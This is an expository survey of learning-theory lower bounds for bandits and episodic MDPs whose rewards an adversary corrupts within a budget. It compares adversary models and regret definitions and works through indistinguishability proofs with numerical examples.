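# Lower bounds and impossibility results for learning under adversarial corruption

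## The learner, the adversary, the budget and the regret

Learning under adversarial corruption is a branch of learning theory. It studies learners that repeatedly act, receive a score and adjust, while an adversary changes some of the scores, up to a limit. Some researchers design algorithms that lose little under such tampering. Others prove lower bounds, which show that every algorithm, or every algorithm of a stated kind, loses at least a given amount on some problem.

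Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, formulated the problem in the way that later papers build on. One of their examples was click fraud, in which a bot makes searches that trigger an advertisement but never clicks on it, so the advertisement looks unpopular and a competitor's replaces it. Fake restaurant reviews do similar damage. Corruption can also be unintentional, since construction next door can temporarily lower a good restaurant's ratings.

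### From one choice to a chain of choices

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. A learner faces K actions, often called arms, for T rounds. Each action has a fixed mean reward that the learner does not know. In every round, the learner picks one action and sees a noisy reward for that action only. For example, a help service might have five stock answers to a common question. Each time a user asks, the service shows one answer and receives a rating between 0 and 1, but some ratings come from fake accounts. If honest users give the best answer 0.7 on average and another answer 0.5, the gap Δ of that other answer is the difference, 0.2.

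Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, study corruption in linear bandits. Each action is a list of d numbers, such as an answer's length, tone and number of links, and its mean reward is the inner product of that list with an unknown vector θ. A rating for one answer therefore gives information about similar answers, so the learner can handle a very large number of actions, K, and d largely replaces K in the regret bounds.

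In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context before choosing an action, for instance who is asking. The best action may depend on the context, so the learner competes with a policy, a rule that maps contexts to actions. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) places this setting between fixed and arbitrarily changing reward distributions, because the observable contexts fully explain the changes.

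In all of these settings an action affects only its own reward, but in an episodic Markov decision process it also affects the next state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines the process by S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps. At step h, taking action a in state s yields a reward between 0 and 1 and moves the learner to a next state drawn from a distribution P_h(· | s, a). After H steps a new episode begins. A policy now specifies an action (or a distribution over actions) for each state and step, and its value is the expected sum of rewards over the episode, a number between 0 and H. A help service that holds a conversation of H turns fits this description, with the state recording what the user has heard so far. The adversary can now tamper with the transitions as well as the rewards.

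### Where the adversary acts

In the protocol of Lykouris and colleagues, one round of a corrupted bandit runs as follows.

1. The learner fixes a probability for each action.
2. Nature draws a true reward for every action.
3. The adversary looks at these rewards, at the probabilities and at the whole history, and fixes an altered reward for every action.
4. The learner draws its action and observes the altered reward of that action alone.

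This weak adversary knows the probability that the learner will pull each arm, but not which arm it will pull. The strong adversary acts after the pull. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), it sees the chosen arm and the true reward, then chooses the reward that the learner observes. Bogunovic and colleagues also let the adversary know θ.

Write cₜ(a) for the alteration to action a in round t, and aₜ for the action chosen. The corruption budget C caps the total alteration over all rounds, and the literature counts that total in two ways:

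- the largest alteration to any action, summed over rounds: Σₜ maxₐ |cₜ(a)| ≤ C
- the alteration to the chosen action only, summed over rounds: Σₜ |cₜ(aₜ)| ≤ C

The first count corresponds to the weak adversary and the second to the strong one. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that this correspondence is an equivalence. A strong adversary can decide in advance how it would respond to each possible action, so its plan is an ordinary function cₜ, fixed before the action is drawn. Its only advantage is that the second count includes only the corruption applied to the action drawn.

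Suppose a botnet plans to take a full point off one answer whenever the service shows it, and the service shows it in 100 of 10,000 rounds. The total corruption is at most 100 if we count only changes to the chosen actions, but up to 10,000 if we count the largest planned change in each round, because the plan applies even in rounds when the answer isn't shown. The totals differ because the learner randomises. If it picks its actions deterministically, the adversary can predict them and alter nothing else, so the two totals are equal. Against a learner that randomises, the strong adversary does more damage per unit of budget, by a factor that grows with the number of actions or dimensions.

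Names for the adversaries vary between papers, and the same name can refer to different adversaries. For example, *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) uses "oblivious" for an adversary that sees the learner's probabilities, whereas Wang and colleagues use it for a third, weaker type, which they call "weak".

| Source | Acts before the draw | Acts after the draw |
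|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | weak corruption, budget C_∞ | strong corruption, budget C |
| Wang and colleagues | "corruption", medium adversary, budget C′ | "attack", strong adversary, budget C |
| Ito | oblivious corruption | targeted corruption |

The word "adversarial" also has an older use, in adversarial bandits, where the rewards follow no fixed distribution and an opponent may choose them anew each round. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, combine the two uses. One adversary chooses the reward vector θₜ, and a strong adversary then corrupts the observation. They point out that the corruption cannot be treated as part of θₜ, because it depends on the drawn action and the learner's regret does not include it.

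### Totals and fractions

Other work, much of it closer to robust statistics, limits the fraction ε of observations that the adversary may corrupt, called the contamination fraction. If no single change exceeds 1, corrupting a fraction ε of T observations requires a budget of at most εT, so a budget of C = 200 covers 2% fake ratings among 10,000.

The conversion works in only one direction, because an adversary with a budget of 200 could instead lower each of the 10,000 ratings by 0.02, which would contaminate 100% of them. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, first introduce C as the number of corrupted rounds, then settle on the summed alteration, which is more permissive because it lets the adversary make small changes in every round.

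A total budget lets the adversary use all its corruption at the start, when standard algorithms make most of their decisions. With C = 200, it can falsify the first 200 ratings. Gupta and colleagues describe a stricter model, due to Kapoor, Patel and Kar, in which the limit on the corrupted fraction applies to every initial stretch of rounds. At a limit of 2%, the adversary can corrupt at most four of the first 200 ratings. In an even milder variant, the adversary controls each round independently with probability η. A bandit algorithm then faces much the same problem as if every mean had been shifted by up to η, and its regret gains a term of order ηT.

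### Two ways to keep score

Regret is the learner's shortfall against the best fixed action, or the best fixed policy in settings that have policies. Let rₜ(a) be the true reward and r̃ₜ(a) the altered one. Then

- regret on true rewards = maxₐ Σₜ [rₜ(a) − rₜ(aₜ)]
- regret on altered rewards = maxₐ Σₜ [r̃ₜ(a) − r̃ₜ(aₜ)]

Many papers bound the pseudo-regret, an averaged version of the regret. In an ordinary bandit with regret measured on true rewards, the pseudo-regret is the expected sum of the gaps of the chosen actions. Showing the 0.5 answer 300 times in place of the 0.7 answer adds 300 × 0.2 = 60 to the pseudo-regret.

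Lykouris and colleagues define regret on altered rewards and treat true rewards as an extension. Gupta and colleagues argue for true rewards in the applications that motivated the model, because a review site wants to satisfy its real users, not fake reviewers. Ito chooses between the two based on whether the corruption changes the outcome itself or only the observation of it. A fake rating doesn't change the user's real satisfaction, so the help service should measure regret on true rewards.

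Regret computed from the true rewards differs from regret computed from the altered rewards by at most 2C, because the alterations change the total reward of any fixed action by at most C and the learner's own total by at most C. This bound counts corruption as for the weak adversary. If corruption is counted as for the strong adversary and the actions not chosen keep their true rewards, the difference is at most C.

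An example shows that the constant 2 cannot be reduced. Two answers each earn 1 or 0 with equal chance, and the learner always shows answer A. Whenever A earns 1 and B earns 0, the adversary swaps the two rewards. Each swap uses one unit of budget and changes the difference between the rewards by two. The answers are equally good, so the pseudo-regret on true rewards is zero, while on altered rewards it reaches 2C.

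A shift of order C does not change the order of a regret guarantee that already contains a term of order C, so Bogunovic and colleagues set the matter aside. But the shift weakens a tighter guarantee. With C = 200, a guarantee that regret is at most 50 on altered rewards allows regret of up to 450 on true rewards.

### Rates without corruption

Regret is O(g) if it is at most a constant times g, and Ω(g) if it is at least a constant times g. Õ(g) is like O(g) but also ignores logarithmic factors. Upper bounds usually use O or Õ, and lower bounds use Ω.

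The constants can be large enough to matter. The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues begins by pulling each action about 1024 · ln((8K/δ) · log₂ T) times, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With five answers, δ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, it would have to show each answer roughly 11,100 times, which is more than the total number of rounds. The theorem is correct, but it offers no protection at this scale. Gupta and colleagues presumably chose the constant to keep the proof simple.

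Every bound with corruption needs the uncorrupted regret as a benchmark, and bandits have two such benchmarks. The gap-dependent rate is log T / Δ for each inferior action, because a learner needs on the order of log T / Δ² pulls to tell an action with gap Δ from the best one, and each pull adds Δ to the regret. The worst-case, or minimax, rate does not depend on the gap. It is √(KT) for K actions, or √T when the number of actions is fixed, and Slivkins gives the proof that no algorithm can beat it on every instance.

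The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) has an exercise that connects the two. With two actions, regret never exceeds ΔT, the cost of being wrong every time. For T = 10,000 and with constants left out:

| Gap Δ | ln T / Δ | ΔT | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46 | 2,000 | 46 |
| 0.03 | 307 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 9,210 | 10 | 10 |

The hardest gap for this method is of intermediate size, because large gaps are easy to detect and mistakes over tiny gaps add little regret. It lies near √(ln T / T), about 0.03 here, and yields regret of order √(T ln T). More careful algorithms remove the logarithm.

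A gap-dependent lower bound always requires a condition on the algorithm. A service that always shows answer A has zero regret when A is best, so no bound of order log T / Δ can hold for every algorithm on every instance. Wang and colleagues state their bound for consistent algorithms, whose regret without corruption grows more slowly than any positive power of T.

In the richer settings, the worst-case benchmarks also grow with the square root of the number of rounds or episodes. Di and Gu give d√T for linear bandits, or √(dT log K) when there are K actions. Chen and colleagues give √(SAH³N), up to logarithmic factors, for an episodic Markov decision process over N episodes when N is large enough.

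### Before quoting a bound

Two papers can print the same formula and mean different things by it. Four questions settle which claim is on the table.

- Does the adversary act before or after the learner draws its action? An algorithm that withstands the strong adversary also withstands the weak one at the same budget. Lower bounds transfer the opposite way, from weak to strong.
- Which rewards count? On true rewards, regret of order C is unavoidable even for a learner that knows C. On altered rewards, algorithms built for adversarial bandits can keep regret to order √T against a weak adversary with any budget.
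- Does the learner know C, or at least a ceiling on it? Against the strong adversary, Wang and colleagues guarantee √(KT) + KC to a learner that knows the budget and √(KT) + KC² to one that does not, up to logarithms. With K = 5 and C = 200 the corruption terms are 1,000 and 200,000, and in a run of 10,000 rounds the larger figure guarantees nothing.
- Is the corruption a total or a fraction? If C stays fixed while T grows, a loss of order C fades to nothing per round. If the adversary holds a constant fraction ε, the same loss is of order εT, and the learner goes on losing about ε per round however long it runs.

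## Proving a lower bound with environments the learner cannot tell apart

The proof that regret of order C is unavoidable on true rewards takes only a few lines, and most lower bounds in this field follow its pattern:

1. Choose two or more environments with different best actions.
2. For each environment, design alterations that make the feedback look the same in all of them.
3. Count how many rounds of this the budget covers.
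4. Show that during those rounds every learner often chooses badly in at least one environment.

The proof fixes a separate adversary for each environment, so the adversary may know which one is true. The learner may know everything else, including the list of environments, the adversary's plan and the size of the budget.

### The two-arm proof

The following example fills in the details of the simplest case, which Lykouris and colleagues sketch. A help service has two answers, A and B, and ratings have no noise. In the A-best environment, A always earns 1 and B always earns 0. In the B-best environment, the values are reversed. For the first C rounds, the adversary lowers the better answer's rating from 1 to 0. This uses one unit of budget per round, so the budget lasts exactly C rounds (assuming C is a whole number no larger than T).

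During those rounds the learner sees a 0 whatever it does. Its choices can depend only on its own coin tosses and a string of zeros, so they have the same distribution in both environments. Let N_A and N_B be the expected number of times it shows each answer, with N_A + N_B = C. Then

- in the A-best environment, expected regret is at least N_B
- in the B-best environment, expected regret is at least N_A

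The two numbers add up to C, so the larger is at least C/2. With C = 200, every learner has expected regret of at least 100 in one of the environments.

The argument requires no assumption about how the learner behaves without corruption. A learner that knows C = 200 can ignore the first 200 ratings and then find the better answer from a single honest rating, but it still has to show an answer in each of the first 200 rounds. The weak adversary can carry out this attack, so the bound also holds against the strong adversary.

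The bad environment depends on the learner. For example, a service that always shows A loses only in the environment where B is best. The theorem therefore shows that every algorithm has a bad environment, which may differ from one algorithm to another.

A similar count bounds the regret in single runs. In any run, the learner gives one of the two answers in at least 100 of the 200 rounds, so in at least one environment the regret reaches 100 with probability at least 1/2. This needs a separate argument because, as *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) points out, a lower bound on expected regret does not imply one on the regret itself. For example, a learner whose regret is 10,000 in 1% of runs and zero in the rest also has an expected regret of 100.

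The size of the gap cancels out. If the better answer leads by Δ, hiding the lead costs Δ per round and the budget lasts C/Δ rounds, but each wrong choice now costs only Δ. The bound stays at C/2 until the budget outlasts the run. For C = 200 and T = 10,000:

| Gap Δ | Rounds the adversary can hide it | Regret in one environment, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 100 |
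| 0.005 | 10,000, with budget left over | 25 |

The constant in the lower bound doubles if the adversary can hide the same gap with half as much corruption per round. Bogunovic and colleagues use two arms with rewards of 1 and −1, and their adversary moves both to 0. Each round uses one unit of the budget C and hides a gap of two, so the regret is at least C, rounded down. On a scale from 0 to 1, the adversary would report 1/2 for both answers, a budget of 200 would last 400 rounds, and the bound would rise from 100 to 200. This works only if 1/2 is a possible rating, which rules out a thumbs-up button that allows only 0 and 1.

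The proof also works with contexts. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) has the learner first see a number x drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. One arm always gives a reward of 0, while the other gives x in one environment and −x in the other. The adversary reports 0 for both arms in the first C rounds, which uses at most one unit of corruption per round. Whichever arm the learner picks, its regrets for that round in the two environments add up to |x|, which averages 1/2. Total regret is therefore at least C/4 in one of the environments, or 50 when C = 200.

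### Noisy rewards

Real ratings vary from user to user. Suppose that each rating is 0 or 1, and that honest users give a 1 to the better answer with probability 0.7 and to the worse one with probability 0.5. The adversary now has to make ratings drawn with one probability look like ratings drawn with another.

The adversary can make the better answer's ratings look like the worse answer's by thinning. When the better answer earns a 1, the adversary keeps it with probability 5/7 and otherwise changes it to 0. It leaves every 0 alone. The reported rating is then 1 with probability 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5, as for the worse answer. The adversary changes a rating with probability 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2, so the average alteration per rating is 0.2, the difference between the two means. No method can use a smaller average alteration, because it must be at least as large as the change in the mean.

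*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) extends this to other reward distributions, including event counts and averages over batches of users. The adversary finds the percentile of the true reward in the better arm's distribution and reports the reward at the same percentile of the worse arm's. In the families of distributions the paper studies, the reported reward never exceeds the true one, so the average size of the change is again exactly the difference in means.

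The total corruption is now random, which matters when the budget is a hard limit. With C = 200, the adversary could thin ratings for 1,000 rounds with an average total corruption of 200, but it would exceed the budget in nearly half of all runs. Kim and colleagues solve this with a stopping rule. At the first alteration that would exceed the budget, the adversary leaves the rating unchanged and makes no further alterations. The researchers then compare this attack with an ideal one that has no limit. The two agree unless the ideal attack exceeds C, so it is enough to keep the average total corruption well below C and bound the probability that the ideal attack exceeds it.

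For the two coins, this can be done crudely or carefully:

- Markov's inequality says that a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k. Plan for 250 rounds, with an average cost of 50. The chance of exceeding 200 is then at most 1/4. Under the ideal attack, regret averages 250 × 0.2 / 2 = 25 over the two environments. It can never exceed 50 in these rounds, so overruns remove at most 12.5, and the bound is 12.5.
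- The number of altered ratings follows a binomial distribution, which is much more concentrated than Markov's inequality assumes. Plan for 850 rounds, with an average cost of 170. The adversary overruns in only about 0.5% of runs, and the bound is 84.

Both calculations prove regret of order C, but the choice of tail bound changes the constant almost sevenfold here. A reader who wants an actual number therefore needs to know which tail bound the proof used.

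This problem does not arise in some models. If the noise is additive and rewards are unbounded, the adversary can subtract the gap without changing the noise, so the corruption is the same size every time. In *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025), the adversary changes the mean of the distribution from which the reward is drawn, and corruption is measured by the shift in that mean.

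**Feedback that is only close.** Noise also helps the adversary, because the feedback no longer has to coincide exactly. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Apply it to the learner's whole record of actions and ratings over n rounds, and let f be the share of those rounds in which the learner shows B. Then

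E_A[f] + E_B[1 − f] ≥ 1 − TV,

where E_A and E_B are averages in the A-best and B-best environments. The inequality holds because f lies between 0 and 1, so its average can differ by at most TV between the two. Multiplying by nΔ turns the left side into the sum of the two regrets, so one of them is at least nΔ(1 − TV)/2. At TV = 0 this is the earlier bound.

Computing TV for a long record is hard, so most proofs use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same outcome. KL is easier to compute because, by the chain rule, the divergence of the whole record is the sum over arms of the expected number of pulls times the divergence of a single pull. Pinsker's inequality then gives TV ≤ √(KL/2).

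Take T = 10,000 and a budget of 20, in the model where corruption is measured by the shift in the mean. The better answer has mean 0.507 and the other 0.5. The adversary lowers 0.507 to 0.505 in every round, which uses the whole budget, since 0.002 × 10,000 = 20. Each rating then contributes a divergence of about 2 × 0.005² = 0.00005, so 10,000 ratings contribute about 0.5, and the total variation distance is at most 0.5. The regret in one environment is therefore at least 10,000 × 0.007 × 0.5 / 2 = 17.5. Noise alone, with a gap of 0.005 and no adversary, would give a bound of 12.5, and using the budget of 20 to hide the gap completely would give 10.

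In general, this construction gives a lower bound of √T/8 + C/4, so a single pair of environments yields both the uncorrupted term and the corruption term. When C exceeds √T/2, which is 50 here, complete disguise gives a larger bound.

Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, prove a lower bound for a family of linear bandits whose smallest gap is Δ. Once C and T are large enough, every policy has regret of order at least min{√T, √(C/Δ)} in some corrupted environment. One way to read the √(C/Δ) term is that an adversary with budget C can cancel a gap of Δ for n = C/Δ rounds. Over n rounds, noise keeps the learner from reliably detecting a difference of about 1/√n, and guessing wrongly about it adds about √n to the regret. Zhao and Tan measure regret on the altered losses. For regret on the true rewards, the two-arm proof already gives a lower bound of order C.

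### Two templates for stronger bounds

The argument extends from two environments to M, where action i is the only good one in environment i and the adversary hides it. A pigeonhole count replaces the comparison of N_A and N_B, since at most n/m actions can be pulled m or more times in n rounds. For example, with ten actions and 500 rounds, at most five actions can be pulled 100 times or more. If the adversary's budget can hide a good action for 100 pulls, the learner sees no evidence of the good action in at least five of the ten environments.

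For learners that randomise, it is simpler to average over the environments. The environment is drawn uniformly at random from the M candidates. While the corruption makes them indistinguishable, the feedback carries no information about the draw, so the learner picks the good action with probability 1/M in each round. Bogunovic and colleagues use d environments in this way to obtain a bound that depends on the dimension d. In a Markov decision process, each environment can have its own secret sequence of actions, like a combination lock.

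If an algorithm guarantees regret of at most R₀ when there is no corruption, it can pull an arm with gap Δ at most R₀/Δ times on average. For R₀ = 100 and Δ = 0.2, that is 500 pulls. An adversary that can alter that many pulls can make a second environment, in which this rarely pulled arm is the best, look the same as the first. The resulting bound applies only to algorithms with this guarantee, and it is the standard way to prove that not knowing C increases regret.

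With noisy rewards, the same cap limits what the learner can find out. Lykouris and colleagues compare an environment where an arm has mean 1/2 − Δ with one where it has mean 1/2 + Δ. For Δ = 1/6, each reward is at most twice as likely in one environment as in the other, so a sequence of five rewards is at most 2^5 = 32 times as likely. If the learner has probability 1/2 of pulling the arm at most five times during some stretch of rounds in one environment, it therefore has probability at least 1/64 of doing so in the other.

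*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) uses a guarantee that fails with probability at most 1/T. A seller posts prices and learns only whether the buyer accepts. The proof gives the seller the same random choices in a clean run and a corrupted run, and the adversary attacks a randomly chosen set of rounds. If the seller rarely posts a price that would reveal the difference, the attack covers all of those rounds often enough that the guarantee fails with probability at least 1/√T. For T = 10,000, that is at least 1%, compared with the permitted 0.01%. The seller must therefore post such prices more often, which increases its regret.

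### How these proofs go wrong

Most errors give the adversary something that the model forbids.

A common difficulty is keeping the attack within the budget. Lykouris and colleagues require the total alteration to stay within C in every run, so an attack that only averages C does not qualify. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) makes the better arm's rewards look like fair coin flips and notes that this attack stays within the budget with constant probability. If the limit must hold in every run, such an argument also needs a rule that stops the attack before it exceeds the budget. The pricing attack is also random, but it needs no such rule because it always attacks the same number of rounds.

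*Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) defines the budget C as an average for one of its bounds. The adversary receives a budget of √(CT) with probability √(C/T) and otherwise does nothing. For C = 200 and T = 10,000, that means a budget of 1,414 about 14% of the time. The bound is valid under this definition, but it cannot refute a guarantee that applies only when the corruption never exceeds 200.

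The difference matters less for guarantees that are linear in the corruption. The bounds of Gupta and colleagues depend on the corruption that actually occurs in a run. If regret is at most a constant times that amount, average regret is at most the same constant times average corruption, so an attack with an average budget is a fair test. This does not hold for a guarantee of order C², because the average of C² can be much larger than the square of the average. In the example, the average squared budget is about 283,000, whereas 200² is 40,000.

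Altered rewards can also fall outside the permitted range. If a thumbs-up is recorded as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, subtracting 0.2 from each rating gives the right mean but produces values of 0.8 and −0.2. No honest user can give those ratings, so the learner detects the corruption immediately and can tell the environments apart. Thinning avoids this problem because it reports only 0 or 1.

The range of the rewards also determines where a published bound applies. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) considers an adversary that can replace a fraction ε of rewards with values of any size. It proves that the error in estimating long-run values is of order at least σ√ε, where σ bounds the standard deviation of honest rewards. The full bound also grows with the weight on future rewards. For σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, σ√ε is 0.05. But if all rewards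 must lie between 0 and 1, replacing 1% of them moves a mean by at most 0.01, so the √ε rate cannot carry over to that setting.

Other proofs rely on information or timing that the adversary doesn't have. An attack that lowers an arm's reward only when the learner pulls it requires the strong adversary. Suppose there are ten arms, the learner picks uniformly at random, and hiding the good arm uses one unit of corruption. A budget of 200 then lasts the strong adversary about 2,000 rounds, but the weak one only 200. A proof that counts corruption only on actual pulls therefore doesn't apply to the weak adversary.

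The two-arm proof fails if the adversary can't choose which rounds to corrupt. In Maity and Mitra's model, the adversary controls each reward with probability ε < 1/2. If uncorrupted rewards have no noise, most observations of an action equal its exact reward, so the learner can recover it by taking the median. Their lower bound needs noisy rewards, whereas the two-arm proof works without noise because its adversary can corrupt all of the first C rounds.

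Finally, an attack that defeats one algorithm does not prove a lower bound for every algorithm. Kim and colleagues prove a bound of order dC for every algorithm and a separate, larger bound for their own. For the larger bound, they use one arm that succeeds half the time and another that rarely succeeds, say 1% of the time. The adversary erases the rare successes, and the algorithm keeps choosing the bad arm because its confidence region shrinks too slowly to rule that arm out. With C = 200 and at least 20,000 rounds, this lasts for 5,000 rounds and causes about 2,450 in regret, with probability at least 3/4. It is still an open question whether a different algorithm could avoid this loss.

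## Which rewards count, and when the cost is linear in the budget

In the two-arm proof, the learner loses C/2 because users prefer the answer that the adversary is hiding. If the altered ratings counted instead, both answers would earn 0 during the attack and the learner would lose nothing. So when true rewards count, every learner suffers a loss of order C, however well or badly it does without corruption. When altered rewards count, whether a loss of order C is unavoidable depends on how fast the learner learns without corruption, and on whether the bound concerns single runs or the average over runs. This all assumes a bandit with separate actions and a weak adversary.

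### Two scores for the same run

Gupta and colleagues give an example in which the two scores differ. Answer A always earns 1 and answer B always earns 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary tosses a fair coin and swaps the two ratings if it lands heads. Each answer's rating is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the learner cannot tell the answers apart during these rounds.

With C = 200, the attack lasts 400 rounds and uses 200 units of budget on average. A learner that picks at random shows B about 200 times, so it loses about 200 on true rewards. On altered rewards, its regret against A is roughly zero, because it loses about 100 over the 200 untouched rounds, where A scores better, and gains about 100 over the 200 swapped rounds, where B scores better.

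Such offsetting gains let Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, keep its regret on altered rewards to order √T at any budget. Gupta and colleagues also consider regret over only the untouched rounds. That regret is 100 in the example, so it is also linear in C.

### The price of logarithmic regret

Exp3 is robust to corruption, but when there is none, its regret guarantee is of order √T, which is weaker than the log T / Δ that algorithms for stochastic bandits achieve. Lykouris and colleagues proved that algorithms with the logarithmic rate can incur regret of order C, even when regret is measured on the altered rewards.

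Their Theorem 4 concerns two arms and an algorithm whose pseudo-regret without corruption never exceeds c · log T / Δ. For any two exponents u < v between 0 and 1, there is a budget C between T^u and T^v, and an instance with that budget, on which the algorithm's regret is of order C with constant probability. This holds even if the learner knows that the budget is either zero or exactly C.

The proof adapts Auer and Chiang's argument for adversarial bandits. It relies on the fact that a learner with logarithmic regret rarely samples the arm that looks worse.

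1. Start with a clean run in which A has mean 1/2 − Δ and B has mean 1/2, with Δ at most 1/6. The algorithm shows A at most c · log T / Δ² times on average.
2. Cut the rounds between T^u and T^v into stretches, each ending at three times the round where it began. The number of stretches grows like log T, and so does the limit on pulls of A. At least one stretch, from round C to round 3C, therefore contains only a constant number of pulls of A on average.
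3. Now take a run in which A really has mean 1/2 + Δ and is the better answer. For the first C rounds the adversary lowers its ratings so that they look as if the mean were 1/2 − Δ, and then it stops. It changes each rating by at most 1, so it stays within C in every run.
4. Until round C, the learner's feedback has the same distribution as in the clean run. Afterwards, only pulls of A could reveal the change, and the learner makes very few of them. By the likelihood-ratio argument from the previous section, it goes on neglecting A until round 3C with constant probability.

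On altered rewards, B scores better during the first C rounds, and with high probability the learner gains at most 1.1ΔC over A in that period. Between rounds C and 3C, the learner loses at least 1.9ΔC, minus a constant, by neglecting A. This second period has to be twice as long as the first, or the early gain could cancel the later loss. The regret is therefore at least 0.8ΔC, minus terms that grow at most logarithmically. On true rewards there is no early gain, and a learner that shows only B until round 3C loses about 3ΔC.

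Here "constant probability" means only that the probability does not shrink as T grows, and it can be very small. Take T = 10¹², Δ = 1/6 and c = 1, and consider budgets between a thousand and a billion. The algorithm may show A about 995 times, and twelve stretches fit into the range, so in at least one stretch it shows A at most 83 times on average. With probability at least 1/2, it shows A at most 166 times in that stretch. Each rating can change the likelihood by a factor of two, so the proof guarantees neglect in the attacked run with probability at least 2⁻¹⁶⁷, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵¹. A guarantee that is allowed to fail with probability 1/T = 10⁻¹² therefore does not contradict the theorem at this T. The likelihood step assumes the worst possible sequence of ratings, and a finer argument would give a larger probability.

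The theorem also guarantees the bound only for some budget within the range, and which budget that is depends on the algorithm, so the theorem cannot give a figure for C = 200.

Theorem 5 covers slightly slower learners, whose uncorrupted pseudo-regret is at most of order (log T)^(1+s) / Δ for some s < 1. The neglected stretch now contains about (log T)^s pulls, so the probability of continued neglect falls with T, but more slowly than any power of T. At some budget between T^u and T^v, the expected positive part of the regret, which counts a run with negative regret as zero, is at least of order T^(u−δ) for every δ > 0.

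At s = 1 the probability becomes a power of T and the argument fails. Lykouris and colleagues' own algorithm for an unknown budget has uncorrupted regret of order (log T)², as does the later one by Gupta and colleagues, so both fall just outside the theorem. Gupta and colleagues noted that a learner might avoid regret linear in the budget, even when measured on the altered rewards, if it accepts a few more logarithmic factors in its uncorrupted regret.

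### Algorithms that achieve a linear cost

Standard stochastic algorithms have regret much worse than linear in C. Active arm elimination, for example, samples the arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose confidence interval falls below another's. An adversary can make it drop the best arm by corrupting on the order of log T early rounds, after which regret grows linearly with T.

A learner that knows C can widen each arm's confidence interval by C/n after n pulls. It then keeps the best arm with high probability, and with two arms its regret is of order C + log T / Δ. However, it incurs the C term even if no rewards are corrupted.

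Lykouris and colleagues avoid this by running two copies of the elimination algorithm. The fast copy is used in most rounds. The slow copy is used with probability 1/C in each round, so it receives at most one unit of corruption on average. Whenever the slow copy eliminates an arm, the fast copy must eliminate it too. If C is unknown, about log T copies run in parallel, each used half as often as the one before, so that one of them is slow enough for the true C.

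However, the copy that can withstand the attack learns slowly. It needs about 1/Δ² samples to drop a bad arm, and collecting them takes about C/Δ² rounds. During those rounds the fast copies may play the bad arm, adding Δ to the regret each time, for a total of about C/Δ. Over all arms, the regret bound is of order KC · Σ 1/Δ, up to logarithmic factors.

Gupta and colleagues replaced the product with a sum. Their algorithm also works without knowledge of C, and its regret on true rewards is of order KC + Σ (log T)²/Δ, up to a small dependence on K in the logarithm. It runs in epochs of increasing length and never drops an arm for good. In each epoch, it uses gap estimates from the previous epoch to allot fewer pulls to arms that looked worse.

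If the adversary uses C′ units of corruption in an epoch of N rounds, it can shift an estimated mean by at most about 2C′/N, so only arms with gaps of that order can look seriously better than they are. Each of these arms gets at most 4N pulls in the next epoch, so the product of gap and pulls is of order C′ per arm. Any lingering effect on the estimates shrinks eightfold with each epoch while the cap on pulls grows fourfold, so the total across epochs stays of order C′ per arm.

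With five answers, four gaps of 0.2 and C = 200, the corruption term is 20,000 in the older bound and 1,000 in the newer one, ignoring constants and logarithms. Regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 2,000, so only the newer bound is informative for a run of that length. Both bounds are linear in C when the number of answers and the gaps are fixed, and the two-arm proof shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate when regret is measured in true rewards.

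### Averages on altered rewards

Theorems 4 and 5 are about regret in bad runs. The average regret over all runs can be much smaller, because the learner gains from the attack in some of them. Suppose, in the proof of Theorem 4, the learner shows B for the first C rounds and switches to A soon after the attack stops. It then finishes about ΔC ahead of A on altered rewards, and such runs offset those in which it switches too late.

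Jin and Luo (2020), in *Simultaneously Learning Stochastic and Adversarial Episodic MDPs with Known Transition*, explain how far the average can fall. For bandits, they present an algorithm they credit to Zimmert and Seldin. In each round, it chooses the action probabilities q(a) that minimise the estimated past loss plus a penalty, a multiple of −Σₐ √q(a), that discourages it from settling on one action too early. It does not need to know C.

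With two actions, the argument reduces to two inequalities. Let N be the expected number of times the learner picks the worse action, so that ΔN is its pseudo-regret on true rewards, and let R be its pseudo-regret on altered rewards. For some constant B,

- R ≤ B · √(N log T), by the analysis of the algorithm
- ΔN ≤ R + 2C, because the two scores differ by at most 2C

Substituting the second into the first gives R ≤ B · √((R + 2C) · log T / Δ). Solving this for R shows that R is at most of order log T / Δ + √(C log T / Δ).

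For T = 1,000,000, Δ = 0.2 and C = 2,000, the square-root term is about 370 before constants. On true rewards, the two-arm proof shows that the loss is at least 1,000 in some environment. The second inequality is consistent with this, since it allows up to (R + 2C)/Δ bad choices. The algorithm still makes these choices, but on altered rewards most of them lose little reward or even gain some.

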